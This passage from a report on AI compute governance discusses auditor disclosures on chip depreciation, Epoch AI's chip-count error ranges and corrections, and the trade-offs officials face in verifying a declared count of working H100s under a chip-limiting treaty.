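Whether an auditor reports a critical audit matter depends on how hard the auditor found the judgement, and one who accepts the usual records for old servers may not find it hard. The absence of a critical audit matter therefore doesn't mean that six years is a safe estimate. Usvyatsky and McKenna caution that naming a matter isn't an accusation, and they cite an accounting professor who says most research finds that investors learn little from these disclosures. But in December 2025, accounting staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets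 regulator, identified asset lives as one of the judgements that AI data centres raise.

Naming the matter wouldn't make a company's failure records public either because, as Cape Fear Advisors notes, auditors can't use these disclosures to publish information the company has kept private. The disclosures also appear only once a year, because auditors review quarterly accounts without giving an opinion on them.

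### Epoch AI's ranges and corrections

Epoch AI has no auditor, but it publishes its methods and code, so outsiders can repeat its calculations, which they can't do with a hyperscaler's depreciation figures.

Where it can, Epoch AI gives a 90% range for its chip counts, which it expects to contain the true number nine times out of ten. Most ranges span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction, so an estimate of 1 million chips would typically have a range of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which reports its revenue and has disclosed some shipments directly. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, because analysts give them little coverage and much of the evidence is indirect.

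In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug in its Nvidia model. The code used higher chip prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, and since the model divides revenue by price, it counted too few chips. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to its original value.

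Epoch AI has now adjusted its prices to fit Nvidia's disclosure, so its model's agreement with that disclosure is no longer independent evidence that the model is right. Checking a model against an outside figure and publishing the mistake are still good practice.

A larger correction followed in March. Epoch AI had used a large Amazon project called Rainier to estimate that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. When it switched to volumes that Amazon had disclosed, the estimate fell to 1.4 million. A typical error range around the old figure would have started at about 1.7 million, above the new estimate, though the actual range may have been wider, given Epoch AI's doubts about Trainium. Error ranges usually allow for uncertain inputs, such as prices, but they account much less well for a poor choice of method.

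The same mistake can also affect estimates of computing power and of chip numbers by different amounts. In January Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. That raised its estimate of Google's computing power by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. An error of that kind would matter a lot for a treaty that limits computing power and very little for one that limits the number of chips.

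### Why caution points in opposite directions

A cautious accountant assumes that chips have a short life, to avoid overstating what the company owns, while a cautious inspector assumes a long one, to avoid overlooking chips that still work. Using either assumption for the other purpose can do harm.

Suppose the owner of the example fleet depreciates its chips over three years. At the end of 2026 their book value would be zero, but about 8,500 H100s would still be working. An inspector who took zero book value to mean the chips were gone would miss them. An inspector who used GATE's rate of 0.3 a year would also undercount, expecting only about 3,000 to survive. A state that wanted to hide chips could cite the claim that they last one to three years as an innocent explanation for an empty data hall.

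The opposite mistake, using an inspector's estimate of chip life in a company's accounts, costs investors and lenders money. An inspector might reasonably plan for H100s to run for ten years. If the owner also used ten years in its accounts, the fleet's book value at the end of 2026 would be $180 million, but its working chips would have fetched only $157 million at March's resale price.

Each kind of caution has drawbacks, even in its own setting. An accountant who assumes too short a life understates early profits, and auditors following AS 2501 must look for bias in estimates. An inspector who assumes that chips never fail will suspect honest owners who have thrown failed chips away.

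### Acting on an unchecked figure

Suppose a scheme that limits chips begins at the end of 2026, and the owner of the example fleet declares 7,000 working H100s. The owner says the other 3,000 failed and that it scrapped them before the scheme existed, so there are no dead chips to inspect. At the most likely failure rates, 3 to 5% a year, 1,100 to 1,800 chips would have failed. Shilov's published rate of 9% is improbable, but it would be consistent with 3,000 failures.

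The officials can't wait for perfect evidence, and they have at least four ways to proceed.

| Option | H100s counted at first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a range | 7,000 to 8,900 | No clear answer if the limit falls inside the range |
| Take the worst case | 10,000 | Honest owners lose allowance for every dead chip |
| Accept the figure for 90 days | 7,000 | Hidden chips can run until the deadline |
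| Make the owner prove each loss | 10,000, less proven losses | Owners with poor records can't prove real failures |

The most honest way to summarize the evidence is to give a range, with the declared figure at one end and the estimate based on a 3% failure rate at the other. Every figure in the range puts the owner over a limit of 6,000 chips and under a limit of 9,000, so further checks are worth paying for only if the limit is between 7,000 and 8,900. In that case, the range can't settle whether the owner has broken the rule.

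**Assuming the worst case** is simple, and an owner gains nothing by exaggerating failures. But it is harsh on an owner who really did lose 3,000 chips, and a state with many old chips might refuse to join on those terms. The worst case also depends on the purpose of the estimate. For a lender estimating the fleet's resale value, it would be 7,000 chips or fewer.

**Provisional acceptance** lets the scheme start while the owner looks for evidence. It needs a rule for what happens at the deadline, such as a return to 10,000, or the provisional figure will become permanent if nobody acts. The risk depends on how quickly hidden chips could do damage. Under the draft treaty described earlier, 130 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in 90 days, so 3,000 could finish one in about four days. Delay matters much less for a yearly import limit, because officials can subtract any chips they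 find later from the next year's allowance.

**Putting the burden of proof on the owner** starts from the same 10,000 but lowers the count for each chip the owner can show has failed. The evidence might be repair invoices, warranty claims or the maker's records of replacements. This gives owners a strong reason to keep dead chips, which makes later inventory balances easier. It also gives them a reason to forge papers, so inspectors have to check the documents with the companies that issued them. A university that threw out failed cards in 2024 without keeping a record would still have those cards counted.

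For a ban on small training runs, the burden of proof should be on the owner from the first day, because an owner who is wrongly trusted for even four days could break the ban. For a yearly export or import limit, officials could accept the figure of 7,000 provisionally while they investigate. They should first record all 3,000 serial numbers, because if even one supposedly scrapped chip later arrived at a repair shop, they would know that the declaration was false.
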